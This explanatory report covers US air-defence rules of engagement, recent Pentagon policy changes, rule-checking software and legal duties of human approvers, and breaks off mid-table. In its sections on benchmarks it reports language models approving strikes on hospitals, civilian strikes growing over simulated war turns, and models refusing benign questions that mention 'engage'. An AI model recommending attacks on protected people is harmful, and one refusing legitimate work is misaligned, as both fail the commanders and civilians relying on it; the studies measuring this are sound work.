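The US standing rules of engagement let a commander use any lawful weapon or tactic for the mission unless a rule restricts it or reserves it for someone more senior. The standing rules for the use of force, which cover tasks such as helping civil authorities inside the United States, require the defense secretary's approval for any weapon or tactic they don't list. Air defence of US territory normally falls under the rules of engagement.

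Commanders adapt the standing rules through numbered "supplemental measures". Measures numbered below 100 need the defense secretary's approval. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run a whole region or function, can approve those from 100 to 199 unless the secretary withholds them. Subordinate commanders can use most of the rest unless a superior has withheld them.

Using more force doesn't always require higher-level approval. In another of the sample messages, a task force commander has to ask a combatant commander for permission to use pepper spray to protect the force from local crime. The task force commander needs no permission to return fire in self-defence.

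A commander who tightens rules that the secretary has approved must notify the secretary as soon as practicable. Someone at the top of the department can then question the restrictions.

### One aircraft under three sets of rules

The aircraft the officer is tracking is still 120 kilometres away and marked with the yellow symbol for unknown. The real conditions for engaging aircraft are secret, so the three sets of rules below are invented, but they follow the public definitions.

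| | Peacetime alert, weapons hold | War, weapons tight | War, weapons free inside the base defence zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has anyone declared a force hostile? | No | Yes, the enemy's air force | Yes, the enemy's air force |
| Response now, at 120 kilometres | Launch the fighter to identify the aircraft | Launch the fighter to identify the aircraft | Launch the fighter and ready the short-range missiles |
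| Who approves the launch? | The officer at the base | The officer at the base | The officer at the base |
| May anyone fire while the track is unknown? | Only in self-defence | Only in self-defence | In self-defence, or once it enters the zone without identification as a friend |
| Who approves firing? | The pilot or base commander in self-defence; otherwise the area air defence commander | The sector commander, after positive identification; the pilot or base commander in self-defence | The base commander inside the zone; the sector commander outside it |

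In all three cases, the standing rules first require forces to use whatever means they have to identify any unknown object approaching defended airspace and, when feasible, to send an interceptor for a visual check.

The cases differ if the fighter reaches the aircraft after eight minutes and the pilot sees only cloud. In peacetime, nobody may fire unless the aircraft does something that shows hostile intent. The wartime officer under weapons tight is in nearly the same position, because the enemy air force's status does not justify firing on this aircraft until somebody can show that it belongs to that force.

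Suppose that, under weapons free, the zone extends ten kilometres from the base. The aircraft covers 12 kilometres a minute, so it crosses the boundary after nine minutes and ten seconds, 50 seconds before it is overhead. The base commander may then order a missile launch against it, even though its symbol is still yellow. If the aircraft is a business jet with a dead radio, the commander could kill everyone on board without breaking these rules of engagement. The commander would still have a legal duty to take feasible precautions, such as calling civilian air traffic control during the previous nine minutes.

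If the cloud clears and the pilot sees that the aircraft is a business jet, nobody has a reason to fire under any of the three sets of rules, so better information matters more here than which set applies.

### Matters of record and matters of judgement

An officer can check some conditions in a record or on an instrument, but others require judgement about facts that no record contains.

| Condition | Matter of record | Matter of judgement |
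|---|---|---|
| Place | Whether the reported position is inside the zone | Whether the position is recent and accurate enough |
| Declared hostile force | Whether someone with the authority has declared the force hostile | Whether this aircraft belongs to it |
| Protected places | Whether the hospital is on the no-strike list | Whether the list is up to date, and whether a listed place has lost its protection |
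| Civilian harm | The threshold, and who may approve an attack above it | The estimate |
| Authority | Who holds it at this hour | Whether the situation is the one that the delegation was meant for |
| Self-defence | What the aircraft has done so far | What it is about to do, and how much force is necessary |

Most conditions in rules of engagement involve both fact and judgment. "Inside the zone" is a largely factual condition, but it depends on a map symbol that software may have placed by dead reckoning. A no-strike list can show that someone has listed a building, but a building's absence from the list doesn't show that it is a lawful target. It may only mean that nobody has checked.

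Hostile intent is the hardest thing to establish from records. An aircraft's recorded speed, course and radio silence can be the same whether the pilot is attacking or has an electrical fault. The officer has to decide from context, such as whether fighting has started elsewhere or a civilian flight is overdue.

### Changes to US rules and their review since 2025

Most of the US changes reported since January 2025 are to policy on who may approve force and who checks the decision. The law of war has not changed.

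In early 2025 the Trump administration allowed senior officers to strike targets without White House approval if the targets were already officially designated as terrorists, according to Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes*. Hegseth confirmed the change, according to The Hill's *Hegseth confirms report on Trump easing rules on military raids, airstrikes*. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, cites more than a dozen current and former national security personnel who said the administration had lowered the level of approval required for lethal force, broadened the categories of targets and inflated threat assessments.

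Hegseth argues that restrictions keep troops from winning. In September 2025 he told senior officers, "We untie the hands of our warfighters", and promised "common sense, maximum lethality and authority for warfighters". When the Iran war began, he said it would have "no stupid rules of engagement". A supporter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *‘No stupid rules of engagement’ for US when it comes to war* said it was "a good thing to constrain the warfighter as little as possible". The argument has some merit when time is short, because an officer with 84 seconds can't consult Washington and a moving target may be gone before an answer arrives.

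Just Security objects that Hegseth treats the rules of engagement as handcuffs, when they carry out national strategy and keep troops within the law. His term "stupid" also doesn't distinguish restrictions a president could lawfully drop from those the Geneva Conventions require. Human Rights Watch is more concerned with the people who check decisions. Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force without publicly citing misconduct, and The Hill reported that he called the three he fired "roadblocks" to a commander in chief's orders. Military lawyers still review strikes. At US Africa Command, they must decide before a deliberate strike whether the people targeted are legal combatants. But the firings may make military lawyers slower to object.

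The largest documented cut was to the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, which the Pentagon set up in 2022. Its staff studied where civilians were, advised on strikes, investigated reported deaths and sometimes argued against an attack. According to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), Hegseth asked the top commanders in early 2025 to choose whether to cut 65 per cent of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington or close the programme. Nine chose the staff cut, while two rejected all three options and asked to keep the whole programme. The Army's acting secretary called the programme redundant.

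Hegseth cut it anyway, from just under 200 people to about two dozen. Central Command had 16 such staff, said it needed at least nine, and had one when the Iran war began. It had warned that cuts would make US operations less efficient through "an increased risk of target misidentification". This warning challenges the case for the cuts more directly than a moral objection does, because Central Command was judging them by Hegseth's own standards. Removing the staff may speed up attacks, but if they also supplied facts about what was at the target, the approving officer has less information to judge by.

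The casualty figures don't settle the question. The Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, excluding its strikes on boats (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) argues that the count leaves out dozens of victims. On the first day of the Iran war, a US strike on a school in Minab killed more than 100 children. Early reports on the investigation attributed the strike to outdated intelligence. Civilian-harm staff might have caught that kind of error, but nobody has shown publicly that they would have.

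Congress also has a legal complaint, because it required a civilian-harm policy by statute in 2018. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials had in effect been shutting down parts of the programme, although Hegseth had never announced a decision on proposals to change it (Stars and Stripes, 2026). Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leadership that it was "in violation of the law right now", according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*.

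By then the department had begun to reconsider. In April its policy chief, Elbridge Colby, had proposed restarting the programme with 70 full-time staff, and Defense One reported in August that a partial revival could come soon. According to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026), the department also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

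Rules for drones over US bases have loosened separately. Commanders could previously act against a drone only inside the base's fence line. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that guidance Hegseth signed in December 2025 removed that limit without setting a new distance, and classed unauthorised surveillance of a designated site as a threat. Because such surveillance now counts as a threat, an officer no longer has to work out whether a drone is about to attack. The officer can check records to see whether the site is designated and whether the drone has permission to be there, but must still judge whether it is watching the site or just passing over.

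*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, in a November 2026 memo, Hegseth ordered officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the counter-drone task force. His reason was that protection against drones should not wait for "self-imposed restrictions", at a time when unauthorised flights over bases have surged. The memo mainly concerns buying and fielding equipment, so it doesn't set out who may fire at a given drone. But having to record each refusal as a risk makes it easier for officials to approve requests.

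## Can software keep its recommendations within the rules of engagement?

Programmers can turn some rules of engagement into code, and navies have used such code for decades. For example, a program only has to check the one digit that marks a track as neutral to avoid recommending a weapon against it. Rules about hostile intent are much harder to code. Armed forces are now exploring whether language models, which learn from large amounts of text to generate new text, can help apply them.

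### Doctrine statements on Aegis ships

Aegis is the combat system that US Navy cruisers and destroyers use against aircraft and missiles. Crews set its automatic reactions with if–then rules called "doctrine statements". The "if" part gives the conditions a track must meet, and the "then" part makes the system warn the crew, recommend an engagement or carry one out. The real statements are secret, but an invented one might read: if a track is unknown, within 40 kilometres, below 300 metres and closing at more than 900 kilometres an hour, then warn the crew. Changing the last words to "then engage" would turn decision support into an autonomous weapon.

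A US military specification for ships' technical manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, describes this arrangement in general terms. Crews insert doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions". The manual must also explain the factors used to evaluate a threat: its position relative to the defended zone, course, speed, altitude and identification. Sensors can measure all of these except identification.

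The crew's settings determine how much the rules may do without a person. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Aegis among systems that can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a human pulling the trigger for each shot. Work (2021) writes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that these automatic modes exist for raids too large for human operators to handle, and that crews can quickly take back control when friendly aircraft are nearby.

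Montgomery (2019) illustrates the risk of the cautious setting with a fictional scene in *Trust in the Machine*. On a US destroyer on peacetime patrol, Aegis is set to require an operator's permission, and a key switch has disabled the missile launchers. The crew has less than five seconds to react to supersonic missiles, and the ship is lost. Montgomery, a Navy commander, describes requiring permission as standard procedure in peacetime.

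*Rules of Engagement Policies Automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System* (Sanders, 2009) goes further, proposing a software unit that would do all the checking of rules of engagement and leave people only the power to override it. The case for this is strongest for ballistic missiles, which leave little time to respond and rarely resemble anything civilian. It is much weaker for aircraft, because an airliner in the same airspace could be mistaken for a bomber.

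### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed an "ethical governor" for armed robots in the late 2000s. The name comes from the governor on a steam engine, which cuts the steam when the engine runs too fast. Arkin's version stands between the program that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out, and it applies two tests:

1. If the attack would break any coded prohibition, the governor blocks it.
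2. If no coded permission covers the attack, the governor blocks it as well.

Arkin calls the permissions "obligations" because they come from orders to use force. If an attack passes both tests, the software then searches for a weapon and a firing position that keep civilian harm proportionate. A person can override the governor but must accept responsibility for doing so. Arkin and colleagues tried a prototype in simulation, using a scenario modelled on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan in which US forces watched a Taliban gathering in a cemetery and held their fire.

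The second test matters most in situations nobody foresaw. A filter made only of prohibitions allows any action its programmers forgot to forbid, but Arkin's governor blocks that action unless they have explicitly permitted it. Existing autonomous weapons have a similar safeguard. Work explains that they compare what they detect with a library of approved targets and don't attack anything missing from it.

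In a decision-support system, the governor would block a recommendation instead of a shot. A wrong block is then less serious, because the officer can still act without a recommendation. But an officer who sees no recommendation may conclude that there is no threat, so the screen should show that a rule has blocked a weapon, and which rule.

### A filter for the aircraft near the base

The short filter below applies Arkin's two tests to the aircraft approaching the base. It determines only whether the software may recommend a weapon. Whatever the result, the software may recommend launching the fighter to take a look.

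```
BLOCK a weapon if any of these is true:
  P1  the third digit of the symbol code is not 0 (not a real track)
  P2  the fourth digit is 2, 3 or 4 (assumed friend, friend or neutral)
  P3  the last sensor report is more than 10 seconds old

Otherwise ALLOW a weapon if at least one of these is true:
  A1  the track is inside the base defence zone, and the status
      there is "weapons free"
  A2  the status is "weapons tight" or "weapons free", a commander
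      with the authority has declared the enemy air force hostile, and
      the identification officer has recorded this aircraft as part of it
  A3  an officer has recorded a hostile act or hostile intent
      by this aircraft

Otherwise BLOCK.
```

The aircraft is "unknown", so its fourth digit is 1 and no prohibition applies. Under weapons tight, no permission applies either, so the filter blocks any recommendation to use a weapon. Under weapons free, A1 applies once the aircraft crosses the zone's boundary, nine minutes and ten seconds after detection. The software may then recommend a missile to the base commander.

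A lawyer can read a filter like this in a minute or two. There are seven possible labels, three weapons control settings and six yes-or-no conditions, so a computer can test all 7 × 3 × 2⁶ = 1,344 combinations in under a second. A language model can't be tested exhaustively because its input can be any text.

### Where the filter fails

The filter treats all its inputs as accurate, including positions estimated by dead reckoning. Suppose the last radar report puts the aircraft 11 kilometres from the base. Ten seconds later its estimated position is nine kilometres out, inside the zone, and the filter allows a missile. The pilot may have turned away and never crossed the boundary. A developer who noticed this problem could fix it by requiring a sensor report from inside the zone.

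A wrong identity is worse. Suppose a commander short of staff lets a classifier fill in the identification officer's record in A2. On a day with 200 airliners and four enemy aircraft, a classifier that finds every enemy and mislabels one airliner in 100 produces six hostile tracks, two of which are airliners. The filter lets all six through without breaking any of its rules. In Iraq in 2003, according to CNAS's *Autonomous weapons operational risk* (2021), a Patriot battery's software identified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which would have been a valid target.

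Better software could also reduce this kind of error. According to an analysis Work cites of operations in Afghanistan, mistaken identification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted, and people made most of those mistakes. Work expects AI to improve identification in air defence, and suggests that better data processing might have prevented the cruiser *Vincennes* from shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. If Work is right, compliance would benefit most from improving the label, without any change to the rules.

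The filter also has a mistake in its logic. Suppose an aircraft labelled neutral fires on the base and an officer records a hostile act. P2 comes first and blocks the weapon, although the right of self-defence plainly permits its use. A test of all 1,344 combinations would reveal the mistake only if somebody had worked out the right answer for each one.

Intent is difficult in another way, because measurable signs of it can mislead. In A3, the filter only records a person's judgement of intent. A developer might try to replace that judgement with signs such as course, speed and radio silence, but a business jet with a dead radio would show the same ones. A radar that switches from searching to tracking a single target often means that a missile launch is close, so requiring this sign as well would prevent the jet from being judged hostile. It would also prevent the filter from identifying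 a hostile bomber whose missiles fly to stored coordinates and need no radar.

Finally, the rules may change while the aircraft is in flight. Suppose a ceasefire begins eight minutes after detection, and the area commander changes the status from weapons free to weapons hold. If the base's software receives the change two minutes late, it will recommend a missile 70 seconds into the ceasefire. Developers could make the filter block weapons whenever it loses contact with headquarters, but an attacker could then block most of its recommendations by jamming the link. Some new orders also have no obvious translation into code. Somebody would have to turn an instruction to use "all means short of armed force", as in one of the sample US messages, into conditions and test them while the operation continued.

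### Language models and the text of the rules

A language model can read an order in plain English, so nobody has to translate it into code first. It can also use facts that no programmer created a field for, such as a note that a civilian flight is overdue. Three recent tests examined different aspects of whether models stay within the law and the rules of engagement.

The simplest test is a multiple-choice exam. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has 519 questions with three options each, based on the Pentagon's law of war manual, its ethics regulation and a Marine Corps training handout on rules of engagement. The handout is a teaching text, not a set of orders for any operation. Models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families drafted the questions from extracts, and people checked that the source supported each answer. The score is the share of correct answers, averaged over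 12 categories such as positive identification and weapons control status, and a refusal counts as a failure.

The team listed scores for 20 models:

- **OpenAI:** GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 Mini, o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-5 Mini
- **Google:** Gemini 2.0 and 2.5
- **Anthropic:** Claude 3, 3.5 and 4.5 Haiku
- **DeepSeek:** V3 and R1
- **Meta:** LLaMA 3 8B and LLaMA 4 17B
- **Mistral:** Mistral 7B, Ministral 14B and Mistral Small 24B
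- **Alibaba:** Qwen 2.5 7B Turbo and Qwen 3 Next 80B

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 scored highest, at 95.4 per cent, and Mistral 7B scored lowest, at 81.1 per cent. Guessing would score about 33 per cent. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released much stronger models since.

These scores mostly measure knowledge of the rules. One sample question describes an attack likely to kill 15 civilians for a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the expected harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. The wrong answers are that no civilian deaths are allowed or that any number is acceptable. A model can answer correctly without assessing whether 15 deaths would be excessive, which is the hard part for a commander.

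Refusals were rare, and even the model that refused most often did so on only nine of 519 questions. But Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3 8B refused questions about weapons control status. Johns and colleagues suspect that words such as "engage" set off their safety filters.

### Recommendations in 136 scenarios

In *WARBENCH* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues asked nine models to recommend actions in 136 scenarios, testing them in January and February 2026. They built the scenarios from conflicts since 1945 and removed the names of countries, places and weapons. The scenarios include human shields, cultural sites and military targets next to protected buildings. A model's compliance score is the share of legal constraints its recommendations respected, counting only the scenarios it answered.

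| Model | Compliance score (%) | Scenarios refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0 | 2.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5 | 0.7 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0 | 1.5 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since replaced the three models at the top. The bottom three are small models, which the team ran on a gaming laptop to represent computers that troops could carry. Phi-3 Mini and Llama-3.2-3B date from 2024, but the newer Qwen3.5-4B did little better. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects them. The larger models made subtler mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality when several goals conflicted.

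Compressing the small models to save memory made them worse. Llama-3.2-3B's score fell from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent at the strongest compression. At full precision, the small models took 27 to 31 seconds on average to reach a decision, about a third of the officer's 84 seconds.

Across the nine models, those that refuse more also tend to comply more, and the larger models do more of both. The rank correlation, calculated from the table, is about 0.85, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Li and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that refusal is "completely decoupled" from compliance. Refusal is still a poor guide for choosing among the models, because GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and complied less. Refusals also depended more on a scenario's subject than on the legal problems it raised. All three closed commercial models refused scenarios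 from the Arab–Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, although the violence and legal problems were similar.

Refusals also complicate the ranking. GPT-5.4 Pro declined to answer 25 scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 declined 11, so their compliance scores cover different sets of cases. Multiplying the share of scenarios a model answered by its compliance score gives a rough estimate of how often a commander would get a lawful answer. The result is 72 per cent for GPT-5.4 Pro and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2, which reverses their order in the table.

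Marking errors are another reason not to read much into small differences between models. Military law experts wrote the checklists, but three of the models being tested, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, applied them. In a trial on 27 scenarios, the best of the three agreed with human experts on 25 (92.6 per cent). The top two models are 3.5 points apart, which is less than that judge's 7.4 per cent rate of disagreement with the experts. Marking errors are far too small to explain the gap of more than 37 points between the weakest large model and the best small one.

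Most violations happened because the model failed to identify a legal constraint. Having models reason before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 points in the five models that could do so. Li and colleagues therefore suggest instructing a model to list three legal constraints before making a recommendation. This takes little effort, and the reviewing officer can check the list.

### Models in a simulated war

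*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested what models do over a longer crisis. Each simulation had six fictional nations, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On each turn a nation could choose up to three of 30 actions, from peace talks to air strikes. Five of the actions were strikes on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

Drinkall ran 30 simulations each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, all of which their makers have since replaced. At least one nation struck a civilian target in about two thirds of the LLaMA-3.1 simulations, a third of those with GPT-4o and a sixth of those with Gemini-2.5. Each simulation had 252 possible actions, since six nations could each take three actions in each of 14 turns. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, so most of its simulations contained a breach even though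 only about 1.4 per cent of the possible actions were breaches.

Civilian strikes also became more common over time, occurring in 2.5 per cent of early turns and 25.3 per cent of late turns across the three models combined. Testing each question in a fresh conversation can't detect this kind of drift.

The simulations don't show how often a model advising a real headquarters would propose such a strike. The models played heads of government with full power to act, and half the actions they could choose from were strikes. Drinkall acknowledges that this may have encouraged violence. The simulations also had no human group for comparison.

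However, the menu named the type of every target. A single coded rule, "no strike on a target marked civilian", would have stopped all of these attacks, whichever model had chosen them. This is a good argument for putting an explicit filter after a language model. Johns and colleagues similarly recommend a separate checker that examines a model's output and refers doubtful cases to a person. The label that the checker reads, like a track's standard identity, should come from a separate source.

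### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force compared software directly with human planners in its DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), which brought military operators and software companies together in Las Vegas in 2025. The Air Force team behind the Advanced Battle Management System, a programme to connect sensors, commanders and weapons, ran the experiments, so the organisation that wants the software also measured its performance.

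The Air Force said that in the second experiment, software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as teams working without it. Major General Robert Claude, who took part in the programme, said afterwards that not all the software's plans were viable. The errors officials described were subtle, such as choosing a sensor that wouldn't work in the expected weather.

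The Air Force reported a more favourable result from the third experiment, in which 97 per cent of the best program's solutions were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the human solutions, which took about 19 minutes. This compares the best program with people in general, so it is weak evidence of how an average program would perform. The announcement also did not include the marking scheme.

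A plan that is valid in this sense can still break the rules of engagement. It can use the right aircraft, fuel and sensor and still send a missile at a track that nobody has identified. The published percentages measure whether a plan would work, and there is no separate figure for plans that would have broken the rules.

Generating many plans quickly can make the reviewer's job harder. If the software near the base offered 30 plans, the officer would have 2.8 seconds to read each one. If 97 per cent of plans were valid, about one of the 30 would be invalid. The officer would do better with three plans and time to check them.

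### From a written scenario to a radar track

A written scenario supplies facts that a real track doesn't. When a question begins "your unit identifies hostile intent," the model only has to choose the rule that follows. It skips the hardest part of the officer's problem, which is deciding whether the intent is hostile.

Suppose a model applies the rules correctly 95.4 per cent of the time, like the best in ARMOR 2025, but the label it receives is right only 90 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, both steps are right in 0.954 × 0.90 = 86 per cent of cases. Perfect knowledge of the rules would raise this to 90 per cent, and perfect labels would raise it to 95.4 per cent. (Some wrong labels would do no harm, so the remaining cases are not all violations.)

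Li and colleagues made their scenarios somewhat more realistic by removing some of the information or replacing it with conflicting reports. They measured decision quality, a score from 0 to 1 for choosing targets, forces and timing well, but did not report a compliance score for these runs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 with the full text, 0.74 with 40 per cent of it missing and 0.52 with 60 per cent missing. Replacing 40 per cent of the information with contradictory reports from apparently credible sources lowered the score more than removing it did, to 0.48. Models tended to follow one report and ignore the other, whereas a careful officer would have asked for another look.

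The track near the base has both problems. There is no radio contact and no clearly matching flight plan, and two sensors may disagree about the aircraft's height. The models received even the damaged scenarios as sentences written by a person, whereas a command system has to build its description from radar returns that may be late or false.

Real systems could also do better than these tests suggest. Johns and colleagues tested the models without giving them the source text or prompting them to reason, but a headquarters could supply the current rules with every question. It could also train a model on its own procedures and pass the output through a coded filter. Newer models may also identify more constraints.

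Low scores on written test cases are more informative than high ones. If a model approves a strike on a building that the text identifies as a hospital, it is unfit to recommend strikes on unidentified buildings. A perfect score shows that the model can apply the rules to correct facts, but the officer still has to find out whether the facts about a particular aircraft are correct.

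## What do law and policy require of the human who approves?

An officer can know all the rules of engagement but very little about the aircraft on the screen. US policy calls for human judgment over the use of force but sets no minimum for what an approver must know or check. The law of war is stricter because it places duties on those who plan and decide on attacks, and those duties are the same whether the information comes from a scout or a classifier.

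### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on human control of weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The glossary has no entry for "appropriate". Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service explains that the phrase requires "broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where, and why" forces use the weapon, not manual control of it (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). On this reading, a commander could study an area, decide to send a weapon there and let it find its own targets.

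The directive doesn't require a "human in the loop". Requiring one for every shot would outlaw the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot. Breaking Defense quoted a Pentagon official as saying that the 2023 text "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

The department relies on review instead. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three officials (two of them the same) must approve them again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, including operator-supervised ones that defend a base against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause doesn't cover the requirement for human judgment.

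The rules for displays are more concrete. An interface must make clear "what actions operators need to perform and which actions the system will perform". The ambiguous "approve" button at the base would not meet that requirement. The armed services must also certify that they have trained operators to exercise judgment. The directive lists both human error and faulty interaction between people and machines as causes of failure, so if an officer misreads a cluttered screen, investigators have reason to examine the screen as well as the officer.

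### Software that only recommends

The directive covers weapon systems and excludes systems that are not weapons. Decision-support software can fall on either side of that line.

The department defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected. Its software may still find and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, rank them and time the shot. The directive therefore applies to a missile battery's own software when it ranks the tracks near the base. The department could argue that a separate program at headquarters that ranks the same tracks and sends the battery a list is not part of a weapon, although a wrong label on a track would be equally dangerous in both cases.

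*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes closing this gap by treating the whole "kill chain", from detecting a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tighter definitions within the existing framework, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. The CSIS proposal would help the officer at the base more, because it could bring the headquarters program under the directive's rules on testing, training and displays.

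Even where the directive applies, its effect depends heavily on what counts as a "selected" target. An operator may select one target or a specific group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a whole type of aircraft. A weapon is semi-autonomous if the officer approves an attack on one track, and autonomous if the officer approves attacks on any enemy bomber that appears. The directive doesn't say how much thought must go into a selection, so an officer who clicks "yes" two seconds after the software proposes a track has formally selected it.

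The directive's wording may change soon. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the defense secretary to update it within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline fell in early September, but the 2023 text was still the latest published version in early December.

Other governments have also avoided requiring human approval for every shot. Britain's Ministry of Defence, in its 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean supervision in real time or limits that people set beforehand. In a 2022 paper for UN talks, China proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but described them narrowly as weapons that kill indiscriminately and that nobody can stop once they start. A weapon with a working stop button would probably fall outside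 that ban.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, applies to an attack whatever software the attacker uses. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out its rules on attacks most fully. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts that the principles of distinction and proportionality bind its forces.

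Distinction means forces may attack only fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions are the practical steps that allow attackers to meet the other two duties. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

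Sending the fighter to look at the unidentified aircraft is not an attack. It is one of the best precautions available. Firing at the aircraft is an attack, and all three duties then apply. (They apply in armed conflict. On peacetime alert, other law protects civilian aircraft even more strongly.)

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time. The law doesn't require the officer to be certain, or to make a check that would take an hour when the aircraft is ten minutes away. But the officer can't skip a check that is available and quick, such as a call to civilian air traffic control.

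The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in promoting international humanitarian law, accepts that commanders may use software to inform a legal decision. But a commander who relies solely on one output is unlikely, in its view, to have met the duty to assess the available information, and it recommends that users be able to check that output against another source. The ICRC sets out this position in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which combines a report it commissioned with its own observations on that report.

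The other source has to be independent of the classifier. Suppose the classifier mislabels one aircraft in ten, and so does an identification officer who works from flight plans and radio calls. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about one aircraft in 100. If the officer instead copies the classifier's label, both will be wrong about one in ten, because the officer's check catches none of the classifier's errors.

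Time pressure can excuse a missing check, depending on what caused the pressure. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an armed force can't choose a method that leaves no time for verification and then use the lack of time as an excuse. The officer has 84 seconds for the launch decision, and nobody at the base can change that on the day. But if a commander makes the same officer responsible for seven such decisions at once, each gets 12 seconds, a shortage the commander created and could have avoided by assigning more officers.

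This argument is persuasive for staffing and for planned attacks, where a force can usually slow down. It is harder to apply to weapons procurement, because a force that buys faster software in response to its enemy's faster missiles has not created the pressure by itself.

Proportionality raises a different problem because software can't measure whether harm is "excessive". A program might estimate that wreckage from the aircraft would kill four people in the town below, but it can't settle whether preventing an attack on the base justifies those deaths. That depends on how likely the attack is, what it would destroy and how much those things matter. The ICRC holds that technical indicators can inform such a judgment but never replace it. A green light marked "proportionate" would hide the fact that someone had already made the judgment by choosing a threshold.

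### Where the legal decisions happen

Final approval is only one of the points at which people apply these duties. Traditionally, different people handle different steps of the targeting cycle. In a report commissioned by the ICRC, Arthur Holland Michel warns that software can merge these steps into one output, leaving the user to decide only whether to trust it.

Suppose a program identifies the aircraft, estimates its intent, ranks it, picks a weapon and predicts civilian harm, and gets each step right 98 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, all five steps are right in about 90 per cent of cases (0.98⁵). The officer sees a single recommendation, which has a roughly one in ten chance of being flawed. Under the older arrangement, a person at each step could have noticed something odd.

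Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that these systems increasingly help to identify, select and nominate targets, and could constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. They therefore dispute the common view that such software is benign because it merely assists. Their evidence comes from reports about Israel's operations since October 2023, so it can't establish how often Israeli officers questioned an output. Even so, if nobody examined a target before it reached the list, an officer who checks only the last step can't make up for that in a few seconds.

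Blanchard and Bruun find that decision-support software raises a different legal problem from autonomous weapons, where lawyers ask whether the user could foresee and control the weapon's effects. For decision support, lawyers ask how far a person may rely on the software when making a legal assessment, and when that person has become a passive approver.

### Five conditions of a real approval

Campaigners and many governments call the standard they want "meaningful human control", a phrase with no agreed legal definition. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch nevertheless largely agree that an approver needs adequate information, time to think, an understanding of the software's limits, and the practical ability to disregard it. Military procedure also requires the authority to order the act, which even a well-informed officer may lack. No treaty lists these five conditions together, but an approver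 who lacks one of them will struggle to carry out the duties above.

| Condition | What the officer at the base needs | What would make the approval empty |
|---|---|---|
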